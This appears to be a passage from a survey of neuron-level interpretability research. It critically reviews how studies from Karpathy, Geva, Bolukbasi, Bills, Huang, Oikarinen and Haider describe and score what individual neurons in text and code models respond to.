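None of this shows that the pictured cells were responsible for the improved predictions. Karpathy and colleagues observed that the line-position cell seemed well suited to predicting the line breaks in *War and Peace*, which come about every 70 characters, and that their LSTM predicted those breaks much better than the 20-gram model did. They did not run the obvious test, which was to fix that cell at its average value and see whether the advantage disappeared. Fixing it might have changed little, though, if other cells carried the same information in a less readable form.

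Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, count the paper among many studies that characterise single neurons. They argue that such studies too often don't verify whether a neuron's properties matter to the network's behaviour, and that inspecting pictures by eye makes cherry-picking easy, whether deliberate or not. The criticism applies quite well to the 2015 cells. A few genuine examples are enough to show that a network contains an if-condition cell, but they don't show that the network uses that cell to handle if-conditions. Researchers could make that second kind of claim with more confidence only a decade later, when they traced complete circuits for strings and brackets in sparse Python models.

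### Geva's 160 neurons

Geva and colleagues sampled neurons at random, which removed the most obvious source of cherry-picking. Their model was a 16-layer transformer with 247 million parameters, which Baevski and Auli had trained on WikiText-103, a collection of more than 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each layer has 4,096 feed-forward neurons, for a total of 65,536. Geva and colleagues drew 10 neurons from each layer and gave the 25 prefixes that activated each one most strongly to one annotator.

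The annotators found at least one pattern for every one of the 160 neurons, and 3.6 on average. Between 65 and 80 per cent of the prefixes, depending on the layer, fitted at least one pattern. Karpathy's far lower figure of 5 per cent measures something different, because he was looking for cells that had learned an interesting rule. The annotators in the later study needed only something that recurred in three of 25 prefixes, such as a shared last word.

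For one neuron in layer 5, Geva and colleagues print the full list of 25 prefixes, 21 of which end in the word "press". The word refers variously to pressing a button, the news media, pressing records and a wrestling move called the Gorilla press, so the neuron evidently responds to the word regardless of its meaning. The annotator also recorded a second pattern, "Press/news related", for four prefixes, three of which end in "press". The annotator did not mark several others that would fit this pattern, such as "At post-game press". Each neuron had only one annotator, so the study could not measure how often two people would have agreed.

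Three of the 25 prefixes fitted neither pattern, and two of those end in "switched". Three were required, so the annotator recorded nothing. The repetition may be a coincidence, or "switched" may be a second, weaker trigger for the neuron that would have shown up in a list of 50. The list also contains "She decides not to press" twice, differing only in capitalisation.

The average of 3.6 patterns is also hard to interpret. Most neurons may be polysemantic, or annotators may have described one pattern in several overlapping ways, as with "press". Geva and colleagues did not distinguish between these possibilities.

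### Surface patterns below, topics above

The annotators classified each pattern as "shallow", meaning a recurring word or phrase, or "semantic", meaning a recurring topic. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones became more common from layer 10 upwards. Geva and colleagues give these examples:

| Layer | Pattern | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ends with "substitutes" | shallow |
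| 6 | military, ends with "base" or "bases" | both |
| 10 | something is part of something else | semantic |
| 13 | ends with a time range | semantic |
| 16 | television shows | semantic |

Later work on neurons often cites this study for the claim that lower layers hold surface patterns and higher layers hold meaning. Geva and colleagues credited earlier studies by Peters and colleagues in 2018 and by Jawahar and colleagues and Liu and colleagues in 2019, which examined what information whole layers contain, mostly by training small classifiers on a layer's output. They added evidence from single neurons, but only ten per layer, which can support a broad trend but is too few to conclude much about any particular layer.

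They checked the trend with a second experiment that needed no annotators. For 1,600 neurons, 100 per layer, they took the 50 prefixes that activated each one most, deleted the first token, the last token or a random one, and measured the change in activation. Deleting the last token had the largest effect, though less so in the higher layers. This would be expected if a lower-layer neuron responds to the word "press" itself, while a higher-layer neuron responds to a whole sentence about television, most of which remains after the deletion.

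The experiment is better evidence than the labels because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what counts as a topic. But it shows only where in the prefix the important tokens are. A neuron that responds to a phrase five tokens back would also be insensitive to the last token, even though such a phrase isn't a topic.

The two labels also don't cover grammar, which makes it awkward to apply the claim to code. Karpathy's nesting cell responded to neither a recurring phrase nor a topic, so an annotator following Geva's instructions would have to force it into one of the two categories. Jawahar and colleagues had located grammatical information in the middle layers of BERT, a masked text model, between surface features and meaning. Much of the structure of source code is grammatical, so a three-way division like theirs seems a better starting point.

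### Predicting the next word from the output weights

Geva and colleagues also proposed that a neuron's output weights promote the words that tend to follow its patterns. To test this they multiplied the output vector *vᵢ* by *E*, the table of weights that the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for each word, and converted the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(v_i E).$$

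They then took the neuron's highest-ranked prefix and checked whether the most probable word under *pᵢ* was the word that came next in the training text. It almost never was in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the agreement rate rose, reaching as much as 3.5 per cent.

Geva and colleagues compare this with 0.0004 per cent for a random word from the vocabulary of about 270,000, which is a very weak baseline. "The" makes up roughly one word in twenty of English prose, so always guessing "the" would probably score about as well as the best layer. The result is still not trivial, because different neurons promote different words and some are very accurate. One neuron in layer 15 promotes "part", which was the next word in 92 per cent of its top 50 prefixes, including "owing in large". For a neuron in layer 12 that promotes "jail", the figure was only 4 per cent.

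Geva and colleagues took the 100 neurons in the whole model with the highest top probability, meaning those that most strongly favoured a single word. Of these, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. The favoured word followed at least one of the neuron's top 50 prefixes for only 46 of the 100.

The low agreement in the lower layers has at least two possible explanations. Those neurons may pass information to later layers rather than promote next words. Or multiplying by *E* may be the wrong way to interpret them, since *E* was trained to decode the final layer's output. Geva and colleagues call their assumption that all layers share one space naïve. So if a lower-layer neuron's output weights favour an unrelated word, that alone is not enough reason to reject the description of its top contexts.

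Even in the higher layers, single neurons rarely determined a prediction. On 4,000 prefixes from text held back from training, between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons were active at once. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any of its neurons. In 60 per cent of the remaining cases, it was a very common word such as "the" or "of". A correct description of one neuron is therefore of little use for predicting the model's output, because that output depends on the sum of hundreds of contributions.

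The study gave later researchers good reason to expect that a randomly chosen neuron's top contexts would share something a person could name, but much weaker reason to treat that name as a description of the neuron. If 10 to 50 per cent of a layer's neurons are active on a typical prefix, then the average neuron is active on the same share of prefixes, which is at least ten million in a corpus of 100 million tokens. The annotators read 25 prefixes for each neuron. Geva and colleagues did not test the patterns on held-out contexts or weaker activations, or switch off any neurons to measure the effect on the model's predictions.

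## Tests that showed where top contexts mislead (2021–2025)

Geva's annotators found a pattern for every neuron they examined, but they read only the top-ranked contexts, all from Wikipedia. Other researchers then tested how such patterns change with the corpus, and how well a description written from top contexts accounts for the neuron's other activations. They worked on text and image models, but people apply the same procedure to code, so most of the problems they found probably carry over.

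### Neuron 221 in four corpora

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked 164,246 Quora questions by how strongly they activated neuron 221 in BERT, a masked language model. Several of the top questions were about the meaning of a song. In a set of 58,645 Wikipedia passages, the same neuron's top sentences opened with a date. In 198,085 sentences from online novels, the top ones described characters pulling a document out of a briefcase or a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Any one of these lists would have supported a confident description of the neuron, but the three descriptions are unrelated.

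To see how common this was, they added a random sample of Wikipedia as a fourth corpus and had people annotate sets of ten sentences. Each set was either the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons), or ten sentences picked at random. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating. Two people judged each set, and a pattern had to cover at least three of the ten sentences to count.

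| Ten sentences shown | Number annotated | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Random sentences rarely produced the kind of patterns people saw in top sentences. When people did see a pattern, it covered about 6.8 of the ten top sentences, compared with 5.1 of ten in the random sets. But the patterns depended on the corpus, and the annotated neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four corpora.

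Going by these figures, a single annotator would have reported a pattern in about a third of the random sets, which is a useful baseline for earlier work. Geva and colleagues had one annotator per neuron and no random sets, so some of their 3.6 patterns per neuron may also be spurious.

### Why the patterns changed

Bolukbasi and colleagues mainly blame the way BERT arranges sentences. BERT represents each sentence as 768 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 768-dimensional space. Similar sentences lie close together, and the four corpora occupy largely separate regions, so a simple classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from these numbers. Ranking a corpus by one neuron picks out the sentences at one edge of its region. Those sentences tend to be neighbours, so they resemble each other even if the neuron has nothing to do with what they share. Ranking another corpus by the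 same neuron picks out a different group of neighbours. This would also explain why random directions did as well as neurons.

They tested this by checking whether the top sentences were about as similar to one another as to their nearest neighbours in the whole space. The match was closer for directions with a pattern than for those without (0.026 against 0.010 on their measure, *p* = 0.0004). The difference was not significant at the 5 per cent level in two of the four corpora when each was tested separately, so the evidence is good but not overwhelming.

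Some of the illusion came from the annotators, who differed in how readily they saw patterns. One found an average of 1.6 patterns per list, another 0.56. Unusual sentences also took up a disproportionate share of the lists. A single Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the most unusual 1 per cent of questions filled 48 per cent of all top-ten places. The illusion persisted even when the researchers removed the most unusual 10 per cent.

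Some neurons did have a stable relation to certain words. The researchers divided each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within a single corpus, this happened for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. It happened in all four corpora for 1.9 per cent of pairs, which is also far more than chance would produce. Top-ten lists would miss many of these relations. In the Quora corpus, for instance, "quick" becomes rarer as neuron 275's activation rises, and a reader of the top ten sentences would not notice that the word was missing.

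### What this implies for a neuron read on Python files

Bolukbasi and colleagues used no corpus of source code, so applying their work to code models is an inference. A collection of Python files also covers only a small part of what a model can process. If all of a neuron's top contexts in that collection are array slices, the researcher has learned only where its highest activations fall in Python files of that type. The same neuron might peak on something unrelated in Java, shell scripts or the English of a README file. Python code itself varies, so a neuron that appears to respond to slices in numerical code could have quite different top contexts in web applications, where slices are rarer.

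The figure of 2.5 patterns per neuron is not a reliable estimate for code models, because the "neurons" in this study are the 768 numbers in BERT's final summary of a sentence rather than units of a feed-forward layer. No function like *f* acts on each of these numbers separately, so there was less reason to expect them to differ from random directions. An informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same illusion, but nobody has established how often it affects feed-forward neurons in code models.

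A defender of the method can reply that it is easy to check whether a description holds across several corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend this check, and it is a good answer if the researcher keeps a separate list for each corpus. They found that the ranges of a neuron's top ten activations in two corpora overlapped only 38 per cent of the time. In the other 62 per cent, a merged top ten would have come entirely from one corpus, hiding the disagreement between the two.

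A defender could also accept the narrower claim, since a description that holds only for Python may be enough for a model that only completes Python.

It also seems worth counting how many neurons share each top context. A generated file or a long table of constants could be a top context for many neurons in a code corpus, as the Snoop Dogg question was on Quora.

### Scoring a description by simulation

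Reading several corpora shows whether a description is stable, but it doesn't give a number for how well the description fits. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, proposed such a number and computed it for all 307,200 feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 XL, a text model. Their procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a few of the neuron's top-activating excerpts, with the activation at each token, and writes a short description.
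2. GPT-4, now acting as a simulator, receives only the description and some other excerpts. It predicts the activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. A program computes the correlation between the predicted activations *s* and the true ones *a* over all tokens *t*:

$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true activations, and a score of 0 means that the two have no linear relation. Correlation suits the task because activations have no absolute scale, and the units of the simulator's predictions don't affect the score.

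Most descriptions scored badly. According to OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, gives an average score of 0.15, with lower scores in deeper layers. A correlation of 0.15 means the description accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variance in the neuron's activations.

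A low score can have several causes. GPT-4 may have missed the pattern, and OpenAI says that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those people wrote. The simulator may have misapplied a good description. Or the neuron may be polysemantic and have no short description. Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 for directions that GPT-4 could describe well, instead of using individual neurons. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report an average score of 0.718 for these directions, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This suggests that the neurons themselves were a major cause of the low scores, although the search optimised for the score, so the directions were bound to do well.

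In code, a parser can replace the simulator for a description such as "a colon inside an array slice", which removes one of these causes. Researchers have since applied held-out scoring to single weights in sparse Python models.

### Top excerpts, random excerpts and a mixture

The score depends heavily on which excerpts the simulator has to predict. Random excerpts test how well the description works on ordinary text, but a neuron that rarely fires may not fire in any of them, which leaves nothing to predict. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a unit that fires on two unrelated subjects, Socrates and Los Angeles, and on only 0.01 per cent of tokens. Five random excerpts of 64 tokens each would have about a 3 per cent chance of containing at least one such token.

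Top excerpts always contain high activations, but they can't show whether the neuron stays silent where the description implies it should fire. Bills and colleagues mostly used a mixture of five top excerpts and five random ones. Atkinson and Feucht describe the scores on this mixture as more encouraging than those on random excerpts alone. That is partly because the mixture contains far more high activations than ordinary text.

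Mixing top and random excerpts can also give a high score to a description that contains little information about the neuron. Suppose a neuron is active throughout its top excerpts, with half of the tokens at 4 and half at 8, and is at 0 throughout the random ones. A simulator that predicts 10 for every token in the top excerpts and 0 for every token in the random ones does not distinguish the tokens at 4 from those at 8, yet its predictions have a correlation of 0.90 with the true activations. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) proves that, in general, a simulator can earn a score from each excerpt's overall level alone.

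This matters more for neurons that stay on for long stretches, like Karpathy's comment cell, than for neurons that fire on single tokens, where the simulator has to find the right token to score well. In code, the explanation "test file" might score very well for a neuron that responds to something much more specific inside test files. Scoring the top excerpts and the random ones separately would reveal the problem.

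Scores from different projects are hard to compare for the same reason. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which still uses simulation scoring, concludes that pipeline choices account for most of the variance in such scores.

### Perfect on the top ten, poor on the corpus

Precision and recall show whether a description is too broad or too narrow. Precision is how often the neuron fires on contexts that fit the description, and it is low when the description is too broad. Recall is how often the contexts on which the neuron fires fit the description, and it is low when the description is too narrow.

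A hypothetical neuron fires on 50 of 1,000 lines of Python. Ten of those 50 lines open a file, 25 open a network connection and 15 open a database. The ten highest activations all fall on the lines that open a file.

| Description | Lines that fit it | Precision, top ten | Precision, all lines | Recall, all lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opens a file | 12 | 10/10 | 10/12 = 0.83 | 10/50 = 0.20 |
| opens a file, connection or database | 55 | 10/10 | 50/55 = 0.91 | 50/50 = 1.00 |
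| calls a function | 400 | 10/10 | 50/400 = 0.13 | 50/50 = 1.00 |

A researcher who saw only the top ten lines would probably choose "opens a file", which misses four fifths of the lines on which the neuron fires. All three descriptions necessarily have perfect precision on the top ten, because a false positive is a line that fits the description but on which the neuron does not fire, and the neuron fires on all ten. Recall is also perfect there, since every line fits all three descriptions.

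### An audit of 300 high-scoring descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured precision and recall for the best of the GPT-4 descriptions. About 1,700 neurons, 0.6 per cent of the total, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and the researchers drew 300 of these at random.

To measure precision, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit a description and use each in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired on them. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for passages on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fitted the description. They checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95 per cent of them valid, and excluded the faulty and ambiguous ones.

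The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week did not fire on "Thursday" in one sentence and fired in another about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The descriptions still averaged 0.56 on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, while descriptions paired with random neurons scored 0.00.

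Within this group, the correlation between simulation score and F1 score was −0.1. However, all 300 simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect.

Huang and colleagues explain with a small example how a poor description can get a high simulation score. A neuron fires only on "2000", and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000 and 2001". To catch the mistake, the simulator must meet a "2001", and only the five random excerpts are likely to contain one. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

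$$1-(1-0.001)^5\approx 0.5\%.$$

In the other 99.5 per cent of cases, the wrong description can score a perfect 1. The precision test catches the mistake easily because half of its sentences would contain "2001".

Defenders can fairly object to how recall was measured. OpenAI had claimed only that a score of 0.8 meant a description accounted for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, so a barely active neuron counted as much as one at its peak. By that standard, the average neuron in Geva's model fires on at least a tenth of all prefixes, and it's hard to imagine a short description that covers so much text. Reporting recall at several thresholds would be fairer. The objection is weaker for the precision figure, because the neuron did not fire at all on about a third of the phrases that fitted its description.

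Huang and colleagues also criticise the wording of the descriptions. More than 30 per cent contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta. They suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, would be better for writing descriptions. This is easier for source code, which a parser can check, than for prose.

### Does the described concept reach the output?

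Precision and recall show what activates a neuron, not whether the model uses it. Bills and colleagues had a test for this as well, which they call ablation scoring. They replace the neuron's true activations with the simulator's predictions and measure how far the model's output changes. As Atkinson and Feucht write it, the score is

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D(m_{\text{sim}}(x),\,m(x))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D(m_{\text{mean}}(x),\,m(x))\big]}.$$

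Here *m(x)* is the model's normal output on text *x*, *m*ₛᵢₘ its output with the simulated activations, and *m*ₘₑₐₙ its output with the neuron fixed at its average. *D* measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ, and 𝔼 is the average over texts. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged and 0 if they do no better than the average. Unlike ordinary ablation, which Haider and colleagues later used on neurons tied to programming libraries, this score can distinguish two descriptions of the same neuron. "Array slice" and "colon" lead to different simulated activations on a type annotation, so they would get different scores. The test needs a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

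In a different intervention, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" but replaced a neuron's activation with its value on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron encodes the year, the model should output 2001. They designed such tasks for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together cover 27 per cent of all the GPT-4 descriptions.

They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted, so they changed groups of neurons. For each concept, they ranked a layer's neurons by how confidently GPT-4's descriptions linked them to it, then replaced the activations of the top few per cent, followed by increasingly larger shares. On most tasks this worked about as well as choosing neurons at random, and only the descriptions about numbers did better.

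The failure with single neurons is not very surprising, because a layer's output is the sum of hundreds of contributions. The result for groups is more damaging to the descriptions. Huang and colleagues also ranked neurons by how well their activations tracked the concept in the test inputs, and groups chosen this way had a far larger effect. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. So the layer did contain neurons that mattered for the concept, but the descriptions were a poor guide to finding them.

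### Scoring measures that miss obvious errors

By 2025 researchers were using many measures to judge descriptions. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 of them with two simple checks, both of which start with a list of the contexts that fit a description. The missing labels test removes half the entries at random to imitate a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds entries at random to imitate one that is too broad. A usable measure should give a clearly lower score in both cases.

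Suppose a perfect description of the invented neuron fits exactly the 50 lines on which the neuron fires. The missing labels test keeps 25 of those lines on the list, and this version of the extra labels test adds another 50 lines to it.

| Measure | Perfect description | Half the labels missing | 50 extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
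| Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.975 | 0.95 |
| F1 score | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Precision doesn't account for missing labels, and recall doesn't account for extra ones. Accuracy, the share of all lines classified correctly, changes little because the neuron is inactive on 950 of the 1,000 lines, and almost any short list classifies most of those correctly.

Only five of the 18 measures passed both checks: the F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union (the number of contexts that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either), and the area under the precision-recall curve. Oikarinen and colleagues present the checks as minimum requirements, so a measure that passes both may still be unreliable.

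Correlation passed when computed over the whole dataset but failed when computed on a mixture of top and random inputs, as Bills and colleagues had done. The reason is probably the same as in the "2001" example: extra labels fall mostly on inputs where the neuron doesn't activate, and a few random inputs will seldom include one with an extra label.

Perhaps the most common evaluation, in which people judge whether the description fits the highest-activating inputs, also fails. Oikarinen and colleagues show that it measures only recall. The finding by Geva and colleagues that most top prefixes fitted a pattern has the same limitation, since a pattern as broad as "contains a noun" would have fitted even more of them.

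### Sampling the whole range and looking for counterexamples

Most of these objections concern which excerpts people examine, and a defender of the method can answer them by examining a wider range. The data that Bills and colleagues released already make this possible. Each neuron's file includes its top excerpts, random samples from several levels of activation and a completely random sample, according to the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software.

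The middle of the range matters for what the model does. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* found in image models that a neuron's effect on the output is spread quite evenly over all inputs, instead of coming mainly from the highest activations. It therefore describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. For the slice-or-colon neuron, such a description would be roughly

$$a \approx 3.8\times[\text{colon}] + 4.9\times[\text{array slice}],$$

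where each bracket is 1 if the context contains the item and 0 if not. This gives 8.7 for slices and 3.8 for other colons, which no single label can do.

Top examples can also be manipulated, which is another reason to look beyond them. Researchers have altered trained image models to change a neuron's top examples. This is unlikely to matter for someone studying their own model, but it could matter if a model's supplier wanted to hide something.

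A sample from the whole activation range needs to be weighted, or it will give misleading numbers. Suppose a researcher tests "calls a function" on all 50 lines that activate the invented neuron and on 50 of the 950 that don't. All 50 active lines and about 18 of the silent ones contain a function call, so precision seems to be 50/68, or 0.74. But each silent line in the sample stands for 19 in the corpus. Counting each one 19 times lowers precision to about 0.13, which is close to the true value. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues use a related method for human ratings, in which a model selects the most informative inputs so that people rate fewer of them.

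Even a large sample may not contain the case that separates two descriptions, so it also helps to write such cases. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a unit that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Three short sentences, with "don't stop", "won't stop" and "please stop", would show that "fires on 'stop'" is too broad and "fires on 'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Bills and colleagues automated part of this. They asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, ran them through the model being studied and had GPT-4 revise the description using the activations, which raised the scores.

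Contrast cases are particularly easy to produce for code, because a program can replace one construct with another and leave the rest unchanged. A script could make the earlier change from `rows[1:4]` to `rows[slice(1, 4)]` in thousands of files. But the altered code may be unusual. Few programmers write `rows[slice(1, 4)]`, so a low activation could mean that the neuron depends on the colon, or only that slices written that way were rare in the model's training data.

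## Reading the feed-forward neurons of CodeGen and PolyCoder (2024)

Geva and colleagues picked neurons at random and looked for what each one responded to. In 2024, Haider and colleagues instead started with a programming library or function, searched two code models for neurons whose top-activating contexts used it, and switched those neurons off. The models became much worse at completing code for that library or function, and usually only a little worse at other code. Haider and colleagues concluded that a code model stores knowledge of a library or function in identifiable neurons, which developers could edit. But their rule for picking neurons was so lenient that chance could explain many of the matches, and they didn't measure the effect of switching off the same number of random neurons.

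### The models, the files and the filter

CodeGen-Mono and PolyCoder each have 2.7 billion parameters. CodeGen-Mono was trained first on mostly English text, then on code in six programming languages, and finally on Python alone. PolyCoder was trained on code in 12 programming languages. Haider and colleagues looked for top-activating contexts in Python files for CodeGen-Mono and in Python, Go and Java files for PolyCoder, which gives four sets of results.

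The 5,000 files per language come to about 1.5 million lines of Python, 2.2 million of Go and 0.6 million of Java. A rare pattern therefore had fewer chances to appear in the Java lists. PolyCoder's training data also came from GitHub repositories with at least 50 stars, so it probably included some of these files.

Fifty contexts for each of 327,680 neurons make 16.4 million contexts per set, far too many to read. Haider and colleagues narrowed them down by searching the text for particular APIs, the functions that a library offers. For NumPy, a Python library for numerical arrays usually abbreviated to `np`, they searched for `np.` and found it in the top 50 contexts of 114,020 neurons. They sorted these neurons into five ranges by the number of matching contexts, then picked up to five at random from each range in each layer. Some ranges held fewer than five, so they read the contexts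 of 15 to 25 neurons per layer, or 480 to 800 neurons for each API.

This is a sensible way to find neurons closely related to NumPy, because a random sample would contain few of them. The neurons chosen this way are therefore not typical of their layer.

### From words in layer 1 to topics in layer 32

These are the CodeGen-Mono neurons that Haider and colleagues chose as examples, with two of the three contexts they print for each:

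| Layer | Description | Contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the word "frame" | `frame_ab.shape[2]`; `start_frame_num = start_frame` |
| 7 | the word "assert" | `self.assertIsNone(ret.exception)`; `self.assertEqual(self.buffer.read(), original)` |
| 11 | array slicing | `lrs[:, -5:-4, :, :]`; `priors[:, 2:])` |
| 14 | mathematics | `m = np.max(np.abs(covmean.imag))`; a comment that contains an equation |
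| 26 | images | `rgb = color.lab2rgb(lab.astype(np.float64))`; `low resolution photo of the {}.` |
| 32 | training loss | `g_vggloss *= self.lambda_vgg`; `(l_d_real + l_d_fake).backward()` |

The image neuron is probably the most convincing. One of its contexts converts colour values, another describes a photo, and the third checks whether a variable called `pic` is an array. All three concern images, but they share no obvious word. Another neuron, which the paper mentions without printing its contexts, responded to an array running from 0 to 255, the usual range of pixel values, on a line with no reference to images. This is weaker evidence because any byte of data has the same range.

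PolyCoder's examples follow a similar order. In layer 1, neurons responded to `runtime` in Go, `has` in Java and `add` in Python. Neurons in higher layers responded to network protocols (Java, layer 21), datasets (Python, layer 22) and errors in network connections (Go, layer 26). However, one Java neuron for errors and exceptions appeared as early as layer 8, which Haider and colleagues take as a sign that the boundary between words and meaning is not sharp.

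They summarise the trend as syntax in the lower layers and abstract concepts in the higher ones, but the examples don't fit that wording very well. The "syntax" in layer 1 consists of recurring words and parts of names, whereas two of PolyCoder's highest-layer examples, Go comments (layer 30) and Java loops (layer 31), are grammatical categories a parser could identify. The lower-layer examples are better described as sharing a string of characters, and the higher-layer ones as sharing something broader, which may be grammar or subject matter.

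The paper does not report how many neurons in each layer fell into each category, so the evidence for the trend is the researchers' impression of the hundreds they read and 24 printed examples. These examples do not look randomly drawn, because 17 of them are numbered 35 or lower. Each layer has 10,240 neurons, so a random draw would usually include none numbered that low. Numbering within a layer is arbitrary, so picking neurons from the start of the list would not by itself bias the examples. But if the researchers picked the clearest cases, the trend would look tidier than it is.

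### Three contexts can fit several descriptions

Haider and colleagues conceded that their slicing neuron might respond to any colon, and several of their other descriptions are open to the same kind of doubt. Each row below gives a rival description that fits all three of the printed contexts, and a line of code that would help to separate the two:

| Neuron | Published description | Rival description | Test line |
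|---|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder, Java, layer 26 | logs and errors | a call to `String.format` | `name = String.format("%d", id);` |
| PolyCoder, Java, layer 31 | loops | a line that opens a block | `if (done) {` |
| PolyCoder, Go, layer 30 | comments | the word "we" | `// returns the length of s` |
| PolyCoder, Python, layer 26 | labels for training | an array with a stated data type | `sizes = np.zeros(3, dtype=int)` |

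The rival explanations may be wrong. For example, the comment neuron's three contexts contain "we never need", "we have" and "we need to check", but the similar wording could easily be a coincidence. Haider and colleagues released the full lists, so the other 47 contexts might settle the matter. A short program could count how many of the logging neuron's 50 contexts contain `String.format`.

Knowing where the activation peaks would also help. If the neuron for training labels peaks on `labels` at the start of `labels = np.array([], dtype=bool)`, it cannot be responding to the array that comes later. A peak on `dtype` would suggest that it is responding to the array.

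Haider and colleagues argue that words rarely repeat across the contexts of higher-layer neurons, and that this proves the neurons capture concepts. The image neuron supports their argument, but `String.format` appears in all three contexts of the logging neuron, and `System.nanoTime()` appears in two of the three contexts of a Java neuron that they describe as responding to time.

### Neurons without one clear pattern

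The researchers also print three neurons from CodeGen-Mono that they consider polysemantic. The clearest case is neuron 1265 in layer 29. One of its contexts is code that reads numbers from a buffer, another is a comment about an image's dimensions, and the third declares a class for testing a website's profile page.

Neuron 1187 in layer 18 is a poor example of a neuron with no single concept. Its contexts are `np.frombuffer(buf, dtype=np.uint8).astype(np.int32)`, assigned to `labels`; `np.asarray(euler_angles,dtype=np.float32)`; and `array_frombytes(buffer, data)`. All three lines convert existing data into an array, which is a good description of the neuron. Haider and colleagues say that labels, angles and bytes don't belong to any one concept, but they evidently read the variable names and missed the operation.

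The researchers interpreted neuron 5533 in layer 31 of PolyCoder more generously, as responding to array declarations. Its contexts fill arrays called `expected_y_min`, `Pixels` and `labels`, which are no more closely related than labels and angles, but this time the researchers focused on the operation. Whether a neuron counted as polysemantic therefore depended partly on which feature of the code the reader noticed first. Having a second reader interpret the contexts without the first one's notes would have shown how often this happens.

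### Where the prediction takes shape

In a separate experiment, Haider and colleagues measured how early in the network the final prediction appears. They converted each layer's feed-forward output into a score for every token, as Geva's group had done, and checked whether the top-scoring token matched the model's final prediction. They did this for every prefix of every line in their files.

In CodeGen-Mono, there was no agreement in the first 15 layers. Agreement rose steadily after layer 20 and steeply in the last few layers. PolyCoder had a little agreement in roughly the first five to seven layers, then less, then a similar rise. This pattern held for all three languages, so it seems to depend more on the model than on the language.

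When the model had seen only a few tokens of the line, however, even the first layer sometimes picked the final token. With longer contexts, up to 188 tokens, agreement came almost entirely from the later layers. Haider and colleagues suggest that completing a common phrase or keyword is enough for a short context, but that longer ones need the broader patterns of the higher layers.

The paper calls the early layers "thinking" layers because they contribute little directly to the output. This is a reasonable guess, but the early layers may only seem to contribute little because the final layer's weights decode them badly. The same caveat applies to Geva's results.

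### How many neurons would match `np.` by chance?

A neuron passed the NumPy filter if `np.` occurred in any one of its 50 contexts. The 114,020 neurons that passed are 34.8 per cent of the total. Suppose that the contexts had nothing to do with the neurons, and that each one was a random piece of the corpus with a probability *p* of containing `np.`. The share of neurons with at least one match would be 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, and this equals the observed share if

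$$1-(1-p)^{50}=0.348, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx 0.0085.$$

If just 0.85 per cent of contexts contained `np.`, random lists of 50 would pass the filter as often as the real lists did.

Haider and colleagues don't report how common `np.` is in their files, but their masking experiment gives a rough minimum, because it used 10,000 lines that contained the API under test. If the lines for `np.` all came from the 1,493,445 lines of Python, at least 0.67 per cent of those lines contain it. At that rate, a random list of 50 lines would pass about 28.5 per cent of the time, so over 93,000 neurons would pass by chance. The true frequency is probably higher, since many of the printed examples come from machine-learning code. Their search pattern also doesn't escape the dot, so it matches any character after `np` and adds false matches such as `unpack`.

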